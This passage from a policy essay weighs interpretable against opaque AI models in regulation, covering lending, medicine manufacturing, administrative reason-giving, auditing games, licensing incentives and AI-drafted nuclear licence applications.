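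Recent work mostly supports Rudin on tabular data. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But opaque models have improved. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) introduced TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables before it is used on a real one. They tested it on 29 classification datasets and scored each method on a scale from 0 for the worst on a dataset to 1 for the best. TabPFN averaged 0.939, and CatBoost, a leading method that combines many decision trees, averaged 0.752. This scale can make tiny differences look large, because the best and worst methods may be only a point or two apart in actual accuracy. Still, a regulator can no longer assume that a simple model will be about as accurate as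 an opaque one on a small dataset.

The evidence on lending is mixed. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin found that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes, and her team's additive model won a prize. But Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, working with the research group FinRegLab, found that more complex models predicted default more accurately. *Trust but Verify* (Gilson, 2022) reports that the complex models were also more equal across demographic groups, which surprised Blattner. Both results may be right, because the contest data had already been reduced to about two dozen meaningful factors, while a lender's AI model might use more than 600 variables, most of which a simple model has to leave out.

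This view also depends on how simple a model must be to count as "interpretable". Rudin applies the word to both five-line tables and additive models, and treats it as a matter of degree. A patient person can trace an additive model by hand, reading a value off each curve and adding the values up. But good results for additive models do not show that a five-line table would do as well. Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. If an agency decides 100,000 applications a year, a fall of one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong decisions, and to make up for them, people reading the model would have to find faults that are together at least as serious.

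The Rashomon set also means that a person can understand the model a court used and still ask why the court didn't choose an equally accurate one that rated him a lower risk. Rudin's rule list, for example, predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three previous offences, which includes a 45-year-old man with four offences and an arrest for each. The scoring table gives the same man one point for his arrests and subtracts one for his age, which puts his risk at 26.9%. These two models come from different data, but equally accurate models from the same data can disagree about a person in the same way.

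Rudin makes two policy proposals that allow for some of this uncertainty. The stronger one would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. The weaker one would require an organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker proposal seems more practical because it produces the evidence a regulator needs, whereas the stronger one works only if somebody has already built the alternative.

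Canada's Drug Agency, which assesses health technologies, has adopted something close to the stronger rule. According to Mondaq's *AI-Generated RWE*, manufacturers who submit evidence from patient records should keep explainable non-AI methods as their main approach wherever these give robust results. Those methods don't have to perform as well as the AI.

### Images and free text

A digital image of a liver biopsy contains millions of pixels that mean nothing individually, so they can't be put in a scoring table. Rudin accepts that short rules don't work for images and proposes a different kind of neural network. During training, it picks out typical parts of the images in each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then classifies the bird in a new photograph by finding parts that resemble these prototypes and adding up the similarities. So far, such networks have been about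 as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on.

Neural networks that classify an image by matching its parts to learned examples are easier to follow than ordinary neural networks, but they don't meet the stricter standard that a person can trace each output by hand. A person can see which parts the network matched, but its learned layers compute the similarity, and they may match parts that don't look alike to a person. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that image compression and faint noise can change which parts match.

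A developer can also use opaque models only for measurement. With AIM-NASH, for instance, a pathologist can check the marked areas of scarring by eye, and a readable rule could replace the networks that turn those areas into a disease stage. This might well reduce accuracy, because the stages depend on the pattern of scarring as well as the amount.

Whether an interpretable model can handle free text depends on the task. An agency can sort letters by topic with a list of weighted words, although the list will miss objections phrased in unusual ways. No interpretable model can write a usable summary of a thousand public comments, so the EPA's alternative to a language model is to have staff read them. Even Rudin's stronger rule would permit the language model here, because there is no interpretable model to use instead.

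### Europe's draft rules for medicine factories

European regulators propose to keep some kinds of AI out of critical work in medicine factories. The proposal is in PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicine inspectors, consulted on the draft with the European Commission. The annex covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as one that accepts or rejects finished products.

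For these uses, a model must be static, meaning it doesn't keep learning while in use, and deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. The draft therefore rules out generative AI and large language models in critical applications. Manufacturers may use them for other work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

Neither condition makes a model interpretable. A deep network with fixed weights can satisfy both and remain opaque. A manufacturer could freeze a language model and make its answers nearly repeatable without making it easier to follow. Most of the draft is about testing. It requires, for example, that the test data be independent and cover all relevant subgroups, and that the model do at least as well as the process it replaces.

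The draft's section on explainability requires manufacturers to record, during testing, which features of the data contributed to each result. Where applicable, they should use methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed. Someone must review the features before the manufacturer approves the test results. That review might have caught the tool that looked for the word "sterile". But it relies on post-hoc explanations, which Rudin rejects, so her view only partly supports the draft.

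None of this is in force. The consultation ended in October 2025 with about 1,300 comments, and on 4 November 2026 Pharmaceutical Online still described the text as a draft. EMA said in February that it expected a final version by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting list early 2027 as the date.

The exclusion of generative AI may not last. Notes from a February meeting with industry include a request to allow language models in critical applications under "a robust risk-based framework" (EMA, 2026). According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), the consultation also suggested support for allowing such models, and the agency held a workshop that summer on guardrails that might make them acceptable. One question for the experts was whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards.

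### What BaFin expects

BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, is often quoted as rejecting black-box models. Reason (2026), in a law firm's summary of financial rules, writes that such models do not meet BaFin's requirements, because a bank must be able to show how its models work and why they produced a given decision. The wording comes from a 2018 BaFin report, which Finadium quotes as saying that supervisors "will not accept any models presented as an unexplainable black box". Nikolova, in *Senior management to be responsible for processes based on big data*, reported that BaFin also holds senior managers responsible for decisions that rest on AI.

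BaFin's reason was that people can gain at least some insight into even highly complex models. It was therefore rejecting an excuse, but it still permitted complex models. BaFin's *Big data, artificial intelligence and machine learning* says more openly that a black-box characteristic "may be justified", for instance by better predictions, although it can increase model risk. BaFin considers explanation methods promising but warns that they are also models, with assumptions and weaknesses. It also wants a thorough justification from any firm whose model changes frequently, whereas the draft Annex 22 would bar continuously learning models from critical use.

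BaFin's December 2025 guidance on technology risks from AI has modest legal weight. It is non-binding, according to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*, and PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* adds that it defines no supervisory expectations. But BaFin's powers are growing. The German law that implements the EU's AI Act took effect on 29 July 2026, as Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced. BaFin monitors AI in finance under this law, and will also monitor high-risk systems such as credit scoring from December 2027, according to PYMNTS's *German Financial Regulator BaFin to Monitor Banks' AI Use*. In France, the Constitutional Council has already set a stricter rule for public bodies, which may not leave a person's case to an algorithm they cannot explain in detail.

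Baker Tilly's *ICT risks when using AI* reports that banks have moved from logistic regression to neural networks and combinations of many decision trees, and use methods such as SHAP to meet their transparency duties. But *Policy Letter 114*, from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, says that some lenders simplify their models and avoid borderline applicants when they cannot predict what they will have to disclose. Loans may then be mispriced, and some people who would have repaid a loan may not get one.

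### Restricting models or auditing them

A regulator worried about opaque models can restrict firms to simple models in advance, or allow complex ones and audit them afterwards. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this choice as a game between a regulator and a firm whose aims may differ from the regulator's. For example, a bank may want to take more risk than its supervisor would allow, and so benefit from a model that underestimates how many borrowers will default.

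The regulator first decides which models to allow and what its audit will examine. The firm then receives training data and builds the permitted model that suits it best. It uses the model, and the loans are repaid or not. Finally, the regulator audits the model, and the penalty for failing is so severe that the firm will always build one that passes. The crucial assumption is that an audit shows only a simplified picture of a complex model, perhaps a handful of weights that stand in for hundreds.

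A simplified version shows the trade-off. Let θ be the part of the best prediction rule that a simple model cannot express. The firm learns θ from its data, but the regulator knows only the average and variance of θ, with the variance written σ². The regulator's loss is the squared distance between θ and the value in the firm's model.

- If the regulator allows only simple models, it can see everything, but θ stays at its average and the expected loss is σ².
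- If it allows any model and does no audit, the firm uses θ + *b*, where *b* is the distortion that suits the firm, and the loss is *b*².
- If it allows any model and an audit reduces the distortion to *c*, the loss is *c*².

Restriction is therefore better than complete freedom only if *b*² is greater than σ². Auditing is better than restriction if *c*² is less than σ², that is, if the distortion left after the audit is smaller than the regulator's uncertainty. Suppose θ is the extra default risk of a group of borrowers, and the regulator's estimate has a standard deviation of four percentage points, so σ² is 16. If a bank understates the risk by two points, the loss is 4, so the regulator should let it use the complex model. If the bank understates it by five points, the loss is 25, and the regulator should insist on a simple model unless an audit can bring the distortion below four points.

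Many explanation tools describe a model's average behaviour, which Blattner and colleagues show is generally the wrong thing to examine. If a firm understates risk by two points for 5% of applicants, the average prediction moves by only 0.1 points, which an auditor could easily miss. A targeted audit examines what the firm has a motive to distort. If the firm wants to distort only one thing and the audit reveals it, the regulator gets the best possible result, because the firm has no reason to distort anything else. Some distortion remains if the firm has more ways to distort than the audit can reveal.

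Penalising firms only for bad results works less well. A bank that expected punishment for high defaults might guard against a recession by refusing all risky borrowers, including many who would have repaid.

To test the theory, Blattner and colleagues used credit reports of people who had recently opened credit cards. They built the most distorted lending models each set of rules would permit, both as simple regressions and as neural networks. The 2021 draft leaves out the detailed findings because the data provider was still reviewing them. A later version reports that complex models under targeted audits did better than simple transparent ones by both the lender's and the regulator's standards, but it calls such audits second-best rather than ideal.

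Rudin could accept the logic of the model and dispute the size of σ². If a simple model is nearly as accurate as a complex one, then θ hardly varies and restriction sacrifices almost nothing. The choice is then empirical, and the accuracy comparisons her weaker proposal would require would settle it for each task. She could also object that the model deals with motives, while many of the worst errors have none. Nobody wanted the pneumonia model to treat asthma as protective, so an auditor who looked only where the operator stood to gain would have missed that rule.

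### Opacity as an operator's choice

Blattner and colleagues take the regulator's limited view of the model as given. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that much of this limit comes from deliberate opacity, their term for operators' choice to withhold information. Operators usually defend this choice by saying that disclosure would help applicants cheat or competitors copy the model. Either claim may be true, but secrecy also hides bias, careless design and decisions that serve the operator at the public's expense. Cofone and Strandburg therefore would not let operators alone decide what to disclose.

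They suggest starting with error rates, because an operator can publish these without revealing its rules or trade secrets. Suppose a licensing model wrongly refuses 4% of qualified large firms and 15% of qualified small ones. Under their proposal, a strong disparity like this would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the operator could rebut by justifying the pattern. Disclosure could also vary by audience, so that an inspector might see the system's design while applicants see less. Even when experts cannot follow a model, its operator can describe the training data and the main design choices.

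Rudin thinks profit is often the reason companies sell models that people can't follow. A company that charges for each prediction has little to sell once customers can do the calculation on a card. It also may not suffer when a prediction is wrong. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a private company's model, which rated dangerously polluted air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin says the public will never find out why, because the model is proprietary. She also says the EPA's free index would have given a reliable answer.

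If operators can choose opaque models, auditing is a weaker remedy than the formal model implies, because an operator that wants to distort its predictions can also choose a design that makes the distortion harder to find. A regulator could require the operator to justify the opacity, for instance by showing how much accuracy an interpretable model would have lost. When an agency buys an opaque model for its own decisions, there may be no separate regulator to require that comparison, and a firm the agency refuses may never learn that a scoring table would have been good enough.

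## The view that a decision needs reasons people can assess

An agency can be right to refuse a firm a licence and still treat the firm badly if nobody can tell the firm why. People who hold this view object when a public body uses its power over someone without giving reasons that the person can understand and dispute. They care less about how a model works or whether anyone can follow it. Making the model more accurate does not address their objection, and making it simpler does so only partly, because a firm that can trace its score by hand may still want to know why the agency should refuse licences on the basis of that score.

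### Why being right is not enough

The philosopher Seth Lazar asks three questions about anyone who holds power: what they use it for, how they use it, and what gives them the right to it. Accuracy bears mostly on the first. A dictator who always decided wisely would do very well on that question, but his subjects would still have reason to remove him.

The other two questions lead Lazar to a requirement he calls publicity. Citizens must be able to find out whether officials follow proper procedures and have the authority they claim. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies each one privately and keeps no record. A constable then orders a passer-by to pick up litter that she didn't drop. The selection may have been fair, but the constable can't prove that he was selected. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable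 any authority over her.

Lazar thinks publicity requires officials to explain themselves mainly to the political community rather than to the person affected, so an agency need not explain every decision as long as it could do so on request. If disclosure would undermine the system, officials can explain themselves to elected representatives in private. The agency has to be able to show which rules it applied, what data it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, and who authorised the decision, but Lazar doesn't ask for a technical account of how an opaque model computes its outputs.

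Lazar also answers London's comparison with medicines. He argues that people can reasonably accept a treatment nobody understands because trials can verify that it works, patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. Public decisions often lack all three. This reply works well for licensing, where an agency never learns how the firms it refused would have behaved. It is weaker for drug trials, because a company can test a tool such as AIM-NASH against expert pathologists.

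### Officials who could not explain their own tools

*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) bases a related argument on why agencies exist. American legislatures delegate power to agencies because officials have expertise and can adapt to new circumstances. Officials who adopt a tool they can't explain give up the expertise that justified their power, so the legislature would have as much reason to hire the software company directly.

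Their main example is Arkansas, which used to have nurses assess how much home care disabled people needed. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm. The people who later sued had lost an average of 43% of their hours. The algorithm treated a foot amputee as having no foot problems, and gave a person with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same care as someone with quadriplegia alone. Officials admitted they didn't know how it worked. In Idaho, lawyers asked why a similar tool had cut their clients' hours, and the agency replied that the algorithm was a trade secret.

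These cases are weaker evidence about opaque models than they first appear. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, worked out what the Arkansas algorithm was doing by comparing its code and handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked him for help. The algorithm was complicated, but someone with access and enough patience could understand it. Calo and Citron also acknowledge that lawsuits may have exposed only the worst systems, or only a small share of the bad ones. Still, if the Arkansas tool had been a deep network, De Liban could have read all its code without finding the rule about feet.

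Their argument also applies less to a regulator that assesses a company's model. EMA's staff can't follow every calculation in AIM-NASH, but they used a lot of expertise to decide which studies to demand and which limits to set.

### Legitimacy as a belief

Abiri (2026) writes in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that "opacity is a legitimacy defect." Lazar considers power legitimate if officials use it in the right way, whatever people think of it, but Abiri considers it legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that it is rightful. He argues that when these people can't tell why a system acted, even its correct decisions look arbitrary to them.

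That is a claim about psychology, which surveys and experiments can test. But if legitimacy is only a matter of belief, a convincing false explanation restores it as well as a true one. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) criticise much of the work on automated decisions for confusing legitimacy with public acceptance, or with values such as accuracy and expertise. Abiri at least chose his definition openly. The criticism about expertise might also apply to Calo and Citron, since an expert agency could still use its power in ways nobody authorised.

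Where an agency can't explain a model's output, Abiri would accept published principles about what the model is for, short letters giving reasons for the more serious decisions, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. But a letter has to give the applicant some reason, and an agency that can't explain the output may have little to write.

### Three kinds of reasons for a refused licence

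"Reasons" can mean the rule the agency applied, the facts that decided the case, or the grounds for using the model at all. An invented example shows why the difference matters. A small firm applies for a licence to run a waste site, and the law lets the agency refuse applicants who are "unlikely to comply" with the licence's conditions. An opaque model estimates each applicant's chance of committing a serious breach within three years. The agency refuses anyone above 30%, and this firm scores 41%.

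| Kind of reason | What the agency tells the firm | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule applied | It refuses applicants whose estimated risk of a serious breach is above 30% | Argue that the law does not allow this rule |
| The facts that decided the case | A fire at the site in 2023 and two late reports raised the score | Correct the facts, or change its conduct and reapply |
| The grounds for using the model | The model predicted breaches by 3,000 licensed firms better than inspectors did | Challenge the tests, for instance because few of those firms were small |

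The firm's best argument under the rule is that a 41% risk of a serious breach leaves a 59% chance of avoiding one, so by the agency's own figures it is more likely to comply than not. It could win on this point without anyone looking inside the model. But the rule explains only part of the decision, because although the agency can state the threshold, what counts against an applicant depends on the model's learned numbers, which nobody can interpret.

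The facts are more useful to a firm whose score is wrong. If the fire happened under the site's previous owner, the firm can prove it and ask for a new score. If the late reports were its own fault, it can file the next ones on time. But with an opaque model, the agency can usually identify the deciding facts only through a post-hoc explanation, which may be wrong.

The grounds for using the model matter most to applicants as a group. A successful challenge to the tests could stop the agency from using the model on small firms, but an unsuccessful one would leave this firm's position unchanged. Even if the model's estimates are perfectly calibrated, about 59 of every 100 firms that score 41% would have avoided a serious breach, and the test results can't show whether this firm is one of them.

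### What a right to explanation would require

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people affected by decisions have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to have a say in the rules, adjust their behaviour to them, and get mistakes corrected. The interest is strongest where people can't avoid an institution and its officials have much more power than they do. Her example of someone who lacks this ability is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he has done or how to defend himself.

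For Vredenburgh, an interest becomes a right if it is important and under threat, if nothing else would protect it as well, and if protecting it doesn't burden others too much. The second condition is the most open to dispute, because evidence that something is wrong might be enough on its own. She answers with the case of Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected after personality tests. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence wouldn't have known what to make of it.

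She concludes that institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. One gives the rule and the main reasons for having it or applying it, so that people can object. The other describes what generally leads to a good outcome under the rule, so that people can plan. The waste firm would learn, for example, that sites with a trained fire officer have fewer serious breaches. This second kind comes from research on many firms, so it differs somewhat from the facts that decided the case. It should do less to encourage cheating, because firms would learn how to become safer rather than how to raise their scores.

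Vredenburgh thinks an account of the general rule is often enough to correct individual mistakes, and her Australian example supports this. The government looked for people it had overpaid in benefits by using an algorithm that spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six therefore appeared to earn A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work and properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see why their debts were wrong without any details of their own case. But this method was a single line of arithmetic. For an opaque model, Vredenburgh would let the agency explain its decisions with a simpler set of rules that roughly matches the model's behaviour. If those rules don't match the model in the waste firm's case, the firm may spend money fixing something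 that never affected its score.

When nobody can describe a model well enough, she falls back on limiting where it can be used. If the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or concerns something people are entitled to, the right rules out an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to learn how to comply. She is more lenient about benefits that people compete for, where it may be enough that everyone is equally well informed. The stricter standard probably applies to the waste firm if the law entitles every qualified applicant to a licence, but it might not apply to a company bidding for one of ten fishing permits.

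She would also give people free experts, much as caseworkers could once tell welfare claimants which form they had forgotten to sign. An adviser who sees many refusals can notice patterns that no single applicant could. According to *Beyond transparency*, the usual ways of explaining algorithms can leave citizens dependent on officials and AI experts instead of empowering them, and that difficulty applies here too. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have reason to want are difficult or even impossible to extract from automated systems. She would judge these systems by their outcomes instead. Studying outcomes could show that the agency refuses too many small firms, but the waste firm would still not know about the fire.

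### Explaining the system instead of the decision

Agencies have a strong reply to all this. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, argue that opaque models can satisfy American law as it stands. They distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what the government is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires the government to justify what it does. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

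1. Neither kind of transparency has ever required the government to reveal or explain everything.
2. An agency can give adequate reasons for using an algorithm by explaining its "purpose, design, and basic functioning".
3. An agency can explain all of these even if nobody can follow how the algorithm reaches a particular output.
4. So the opacity of a model is no legal obstacle to using it responsibly.

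They add that better techniques will make models easier to explain, and that greater accuracy might make government more legitimate. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) argues that responsible automation would serve the values behind administrative law, but he worries that an automated government would lack empathy.

In the licensing case, the agency would publish what the model predicts, which records it was trained on, how it turns an application into a percentage, and presumably how well it did in tests. The agency would also have to say how many wrongful refusals it will accept to prevent one serious breach. Inspectors make that trade-off too but rarely state it, so the public might learn more about it from an agency that uses a model.

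This reply covers the grounds for using the model and the part of the rule that people wrote, but not the facts that decided the case. For some uses that doesn't matter. If the agency uses the model only to choose which sites to inspect, it takes nothing away from the firms it chooses, and they hardly need a personal explanation. The reply is much less convincing for a refusal, because a firm can't correct a mistake about the fire if it doesn't know that the fire counted.

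An honest account of the design must also include what the software prevents officials from doing. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a program that American disability examiners must use and that generates the official explanation of each decision. In one update, the agency blocked examiners from using a particular rule to direct a decision. US immigration officials used a risk tool that could recommend releasing a detainee until their agency removed that option. One study estimated that the change halved the number of releases. A detainee's file could contain a valid rule and accurate facts without showing that the software had ruled out a different answer in advance.

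Coglianese and Lehr's reply works best when a model only measures something. A driver who fails a breath test can learn the legal limit, her reading, and how often the police calibrate the device. She gets all three kinds of reasons without understanding the chemistry, and she can ask for a blood test. Similarly, AIM-NASH's score is opaque, but it describes tissue that a pathologist can examine, and the regulator approves the drug because livers improved more in patients who took it than in patients on a placebo. A prediction that a firm will break the law is different because it describes something that hasn't happened, so the firm has nothing to re-measure.

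When a language model drafts a letter refusing a licence, the letter can cite the rule and the facts, and the firm can check both regardless of who or what wrote it. That may be enough if the law leaves little room for judgement. But where officials have wide discretion, the same model could probably draft an equally persuasive letter granting the licence. The refusal letter then shows that a reasonable official could have refused, but not that any official weighed the case and decided to.

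### Whether machines face a double standard

Officials are not transparent either. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position as a reason. An inspector who turns down a waste firm may be just as wrong about what influenced her.

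John Zerilli and colleagues build on evidence of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). According to Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they worry that people demand a level of explanation from machines that humans sometimes don't reach themselves. Officials justify a decision by referring to their aims and beliefs, and nobody expects them to describe what their neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues argue that algorithms should come with explanations at the same level, rather than descriptions of their internal architecture.

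Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes right. They identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and apply the argument to areas such as automated transport. Their argument gets some support from the idea Zerilli and colleagues start from, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that one can explain a system by its aims and beliefs only while it works as intended. When a chess computer starts making absurd moves, somebody has to look at how it was built. Models also fail in ways that people don't expect. For example, a model might refuse a licence because the applicant had scanned the form at an unusual resolution, which an inspector would hardly do.

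Scale is probably a better argument for asking more of machines. If 50 inspectors decide 400 applications each, a prejudice in one of them affects 400 firms. The same fault in a model that decides every case could affect all 20,000. But a model is also easier to experiment on. An auditor can change one fact in an application and run it again a thousand times, whereas an inspector would soon notice the repetition. Scale therefore justifies more testing, but it doesn't show that each refused firm should get a fuller explanation than an inspector would have given it.

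Human reasoning is indeed hidden, but this matters little for assessing a decision. The law usually requires an inspector to give a rule and facts that together support a refusal, rather than an accurate history of her thoughts. As Lazar points out, an institution can put these on record without examining anyone's private motives. If the facts are false or the rule doesn't apply, the firm can have the refusal overturned, whatever the inspector was thinking.

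Officials and models should meet the same standard, but applying it doesn't help the case for an opaque model. An inspector who wrote only "high risk, in my experience" would not have given adequate reasons, even if her record was excellent. An agency that sends a firm a score of 41% and a description of the software gives it more information than she did, but still no fact about itself that the firm could dispute.

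## The view that trust belongs to accountable institutions

Most people never read a regulator's reasons, however clear they are. Someone who takes a blood-pressure tablet has almost certainly not studied the trials and probably couldn't judge them. She relies on other people who have judged them and can punish the company if it lied. On the institutional view, an AI-based regulatory decision can deserve trust in the same way. People who hold this view worry less about how a model works than about who checks it, what the checkers can see, and what happens to anyone who breaks the rules.

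### Trusting the system around the model

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) starts from the point that people can't judge every model that affects them the way they judge a colleague, by watching how he behaves. There are too many models, and people often don't know that one was involved. They usually can't opt out either. A bank's model will score a customer whether she trusts it or not, so her distrust puts no pressure on the bank to improve it.

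People can trust the system of rules and enforcement around AI models rather than the models themselves. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Richards compares AI with food, aviation and pharmaceuticals, which people don't routinely worry about because they believe that somebody regulates them and punishes breaches. On this account, people rightly distrust AI because they can see that it has no such system.

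The paper draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who thought that institutions depend on shared meanings, norms and power. For AI, that means auditors need to agree on what counts as evidence that a model is trustworthy, and they need rules about what is unacceptable and the authority to enforce them. Knowles and Richards also want something like case law, a collection of past rulings on particular models that auditors could consult when judging a new one. They want enforcement to be visible, so that a regulator that withdraws a harmful model also announces it, because people who never hear of a sanction have little reason to believe in the rules.

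Knowles and Richards therefore want the documentation that developers already write about a model's training data, tests and intended uses to serve expert auditors. Knowles warns that documents aimed at the public would end up like terms and conditions, which hardly anyone reads. Knowles and Richards also think that explaining a model's workings to the public could reduce trust, because it implies that people have to check the model for themselves. This argument is more convincing for the public than for a firm that has just lost its licence, because the firm needs the facts of its own case, whoever audited the model. They accept that people should be able to challenge a model, and they see lawsuits as a useful source of precedents.

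### What the institutions would need

The comparison with medicines and aircraft works only if the bodies that oversee AI are as good as the ones that oversee medicines and aircraft. That takes at least five things:

- a regulator whose staff are skilled enough to find what the operator missed or hid
- independence from the operator, and from anyone in government who wants a particular answer
- access to the system, including its test data and the records of its failures
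- a named person who answers for the decision
- penalties large enough that breaking the rules doesn't pay.

Aviation itself has fallen short of this list. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development, and key officials at the US aviation regulator didn't know. The regulator had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Passengers had trusted the system as Knowles and Richards describe, but it hadn't deserved their trust. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, for 20 months in the United States, which was closer to what Knowles and Richards have in mind.

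Even skilled staff with full access can't follow an opaque model. Knowles and Richards are stricter about this than their comparison with medicines suggests. They write that a model shouldn't be part of the decision-making process if nobody can explain to the relevant experts how it arrives at a decision. Read strictly, this rule excludes every model that is opaque in the strong sense. With their institutions in place, the public doesn't need to understand the model, but the auditors still do. Anyone who wants institutions to make opaque models acceptable therefore needs to explain how a regulator can control a model that its own experts can't follow.

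### Making a bad application a losing bet

One answer is to make the provider prove that its model should be approved, under rules that make it unprofitable to apply with a bad one. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when this is possible. They assume that the regulator sees only the model's outputs on a limited set of test cases, and that the provider knows much more about the model and will exploit this when that is profitable.

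The provider pays a fee, *C*, to enter the market and receives a licence if its evidence is good enough. The regulator caps what the licence can earn at *R*. Suppose the licence is all or nothing, and a non-compliant model passes the test with probability α. Its provider then pays *C* and earns at most α*R* on average, so it expects no profit from applying if α is no higher than *C*/*R*. The regulator therefore chooses a test that a non-compliant model passes with at most that probability. It doesn't have to work out which applicants are dishonest, because providers who know their models are bad have a reason to stay away.

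Suppose a regulator licenses models that screen for dangerous cases, and a model complies if it misses fewer than 10% of them. The fee is £15,000 and a licence earns up to £250,000, so a non-compliant model may pass at most 6% of the time. (Singh and colleagues use the same 15-to-250 ratio in one of their experiments.) The regulator tests each model on 100 dangerous cases that the provider has never seen, and grants a licence if it misses five or fewer.

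| Share of dangerous cases the model misses | Chance of passing | Average gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91.9% | £214,800 |
| 9% | 10.5% | £11,100 |
| 10% | 5.8% | −£600 |
| 15% | 0.2% | −£14,600 |

Even the provider whose model misses 9% has a reason to apply, but the one whose model misses 10% doesn't. Reapplying doesn't help the second provider, as long as each attempt costs another fee and uses new cases.

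If a licence earned more, say £2.5 million, for the same fee, the regulator could let a bad model pass at most 0.6% of the time, so it would have to fail any model that missed more than two cases. The good model that misses only 3% of cases would then fail more often than it passed. The regulator could use more test cases, which cost money, or raise the fee, which small companies might not be able to pay. It also has to know what a licence is worth, and the provider probably knows that better than the regulator does.

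The paper's main result is that a regulator can in this way keep out every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if the non-compliant results form a credal set, which here means that any random mixture of non-compliant results is also non-compliant. Many reasonable rules fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires a model's error rate to be below 10% for men and below 10% for women. One model is wrong for 16% of men and 2% of women, and another is the reverse, so both break the rule. But a provider that sends each case to one of the two at random has an error rate of 9% for both groups and passes. If the regulator treats such mixtures as non-compliant, it must also reject a single model with an error rate of 9% for both groups, because the two look identical in the test results.

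Singh and colleagues see the mixture as a way around the regulation, since the provider has improved neither model. That seems right if the regulator cares about the quality of the models themselves. If it cares only about the risk each person faces, the mixture does satisfy the rule. Either way, a checklist can be unenforceable in this sense even when each item would be enforceable alone, and regulators often write rules as checklists.

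The method also assumes that providers are rational and know how good their models are. A company that overestimates its model will apply anyway, and the test will let through up to 6% of such models. Still, unlike after-the-fact audits, the method discourages applications for bad models before anyone relies on them. It also requires no access to a model's internals.

### AI in nuclear licensing

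The institutional view rests on the assumption that people do the checking. But in nuclear licensing, companies and laboratories are starting to use AI to write applications, and the regulator is starting to use it to review them.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The principles are not binding guidance and deal mostly with AI in nuclear facilities, but they also cover systems that help to design safety equipment. The regulators write that no method currently exists for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety. For nuclear safety, at least, this contradicts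 the view that tested performance is enough.

The regulators want safety to come from the safeguards around the model. Conventional software can limit what the AI can do, and the simplest suitable technology should back it up in case it fails. The plant should have several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one. They also warn about common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several systems at once, for instance because a company has installed the same AI at several reactors.

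In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had drafted part of a licence application. Gordian turned preliminary safety documents for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of material for an NRC application. This took about a day, compared with the four to six weeks a team usually needs. The tool also listed information missing from the source documents. An expert checked the output and, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), described it as consistent with a "Revision 0" document, roughly a first issue that others will correct.

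Nuclear News also reported that the tool had some trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range. Confusing the two is a serious mistake. Suppose gas normally leaves the reactor at 750°C and must never exceed 900°C. If the application gives 900°C as the top of the normal range, the safety margin disappears, even though a reader could find both numbers in the sources.

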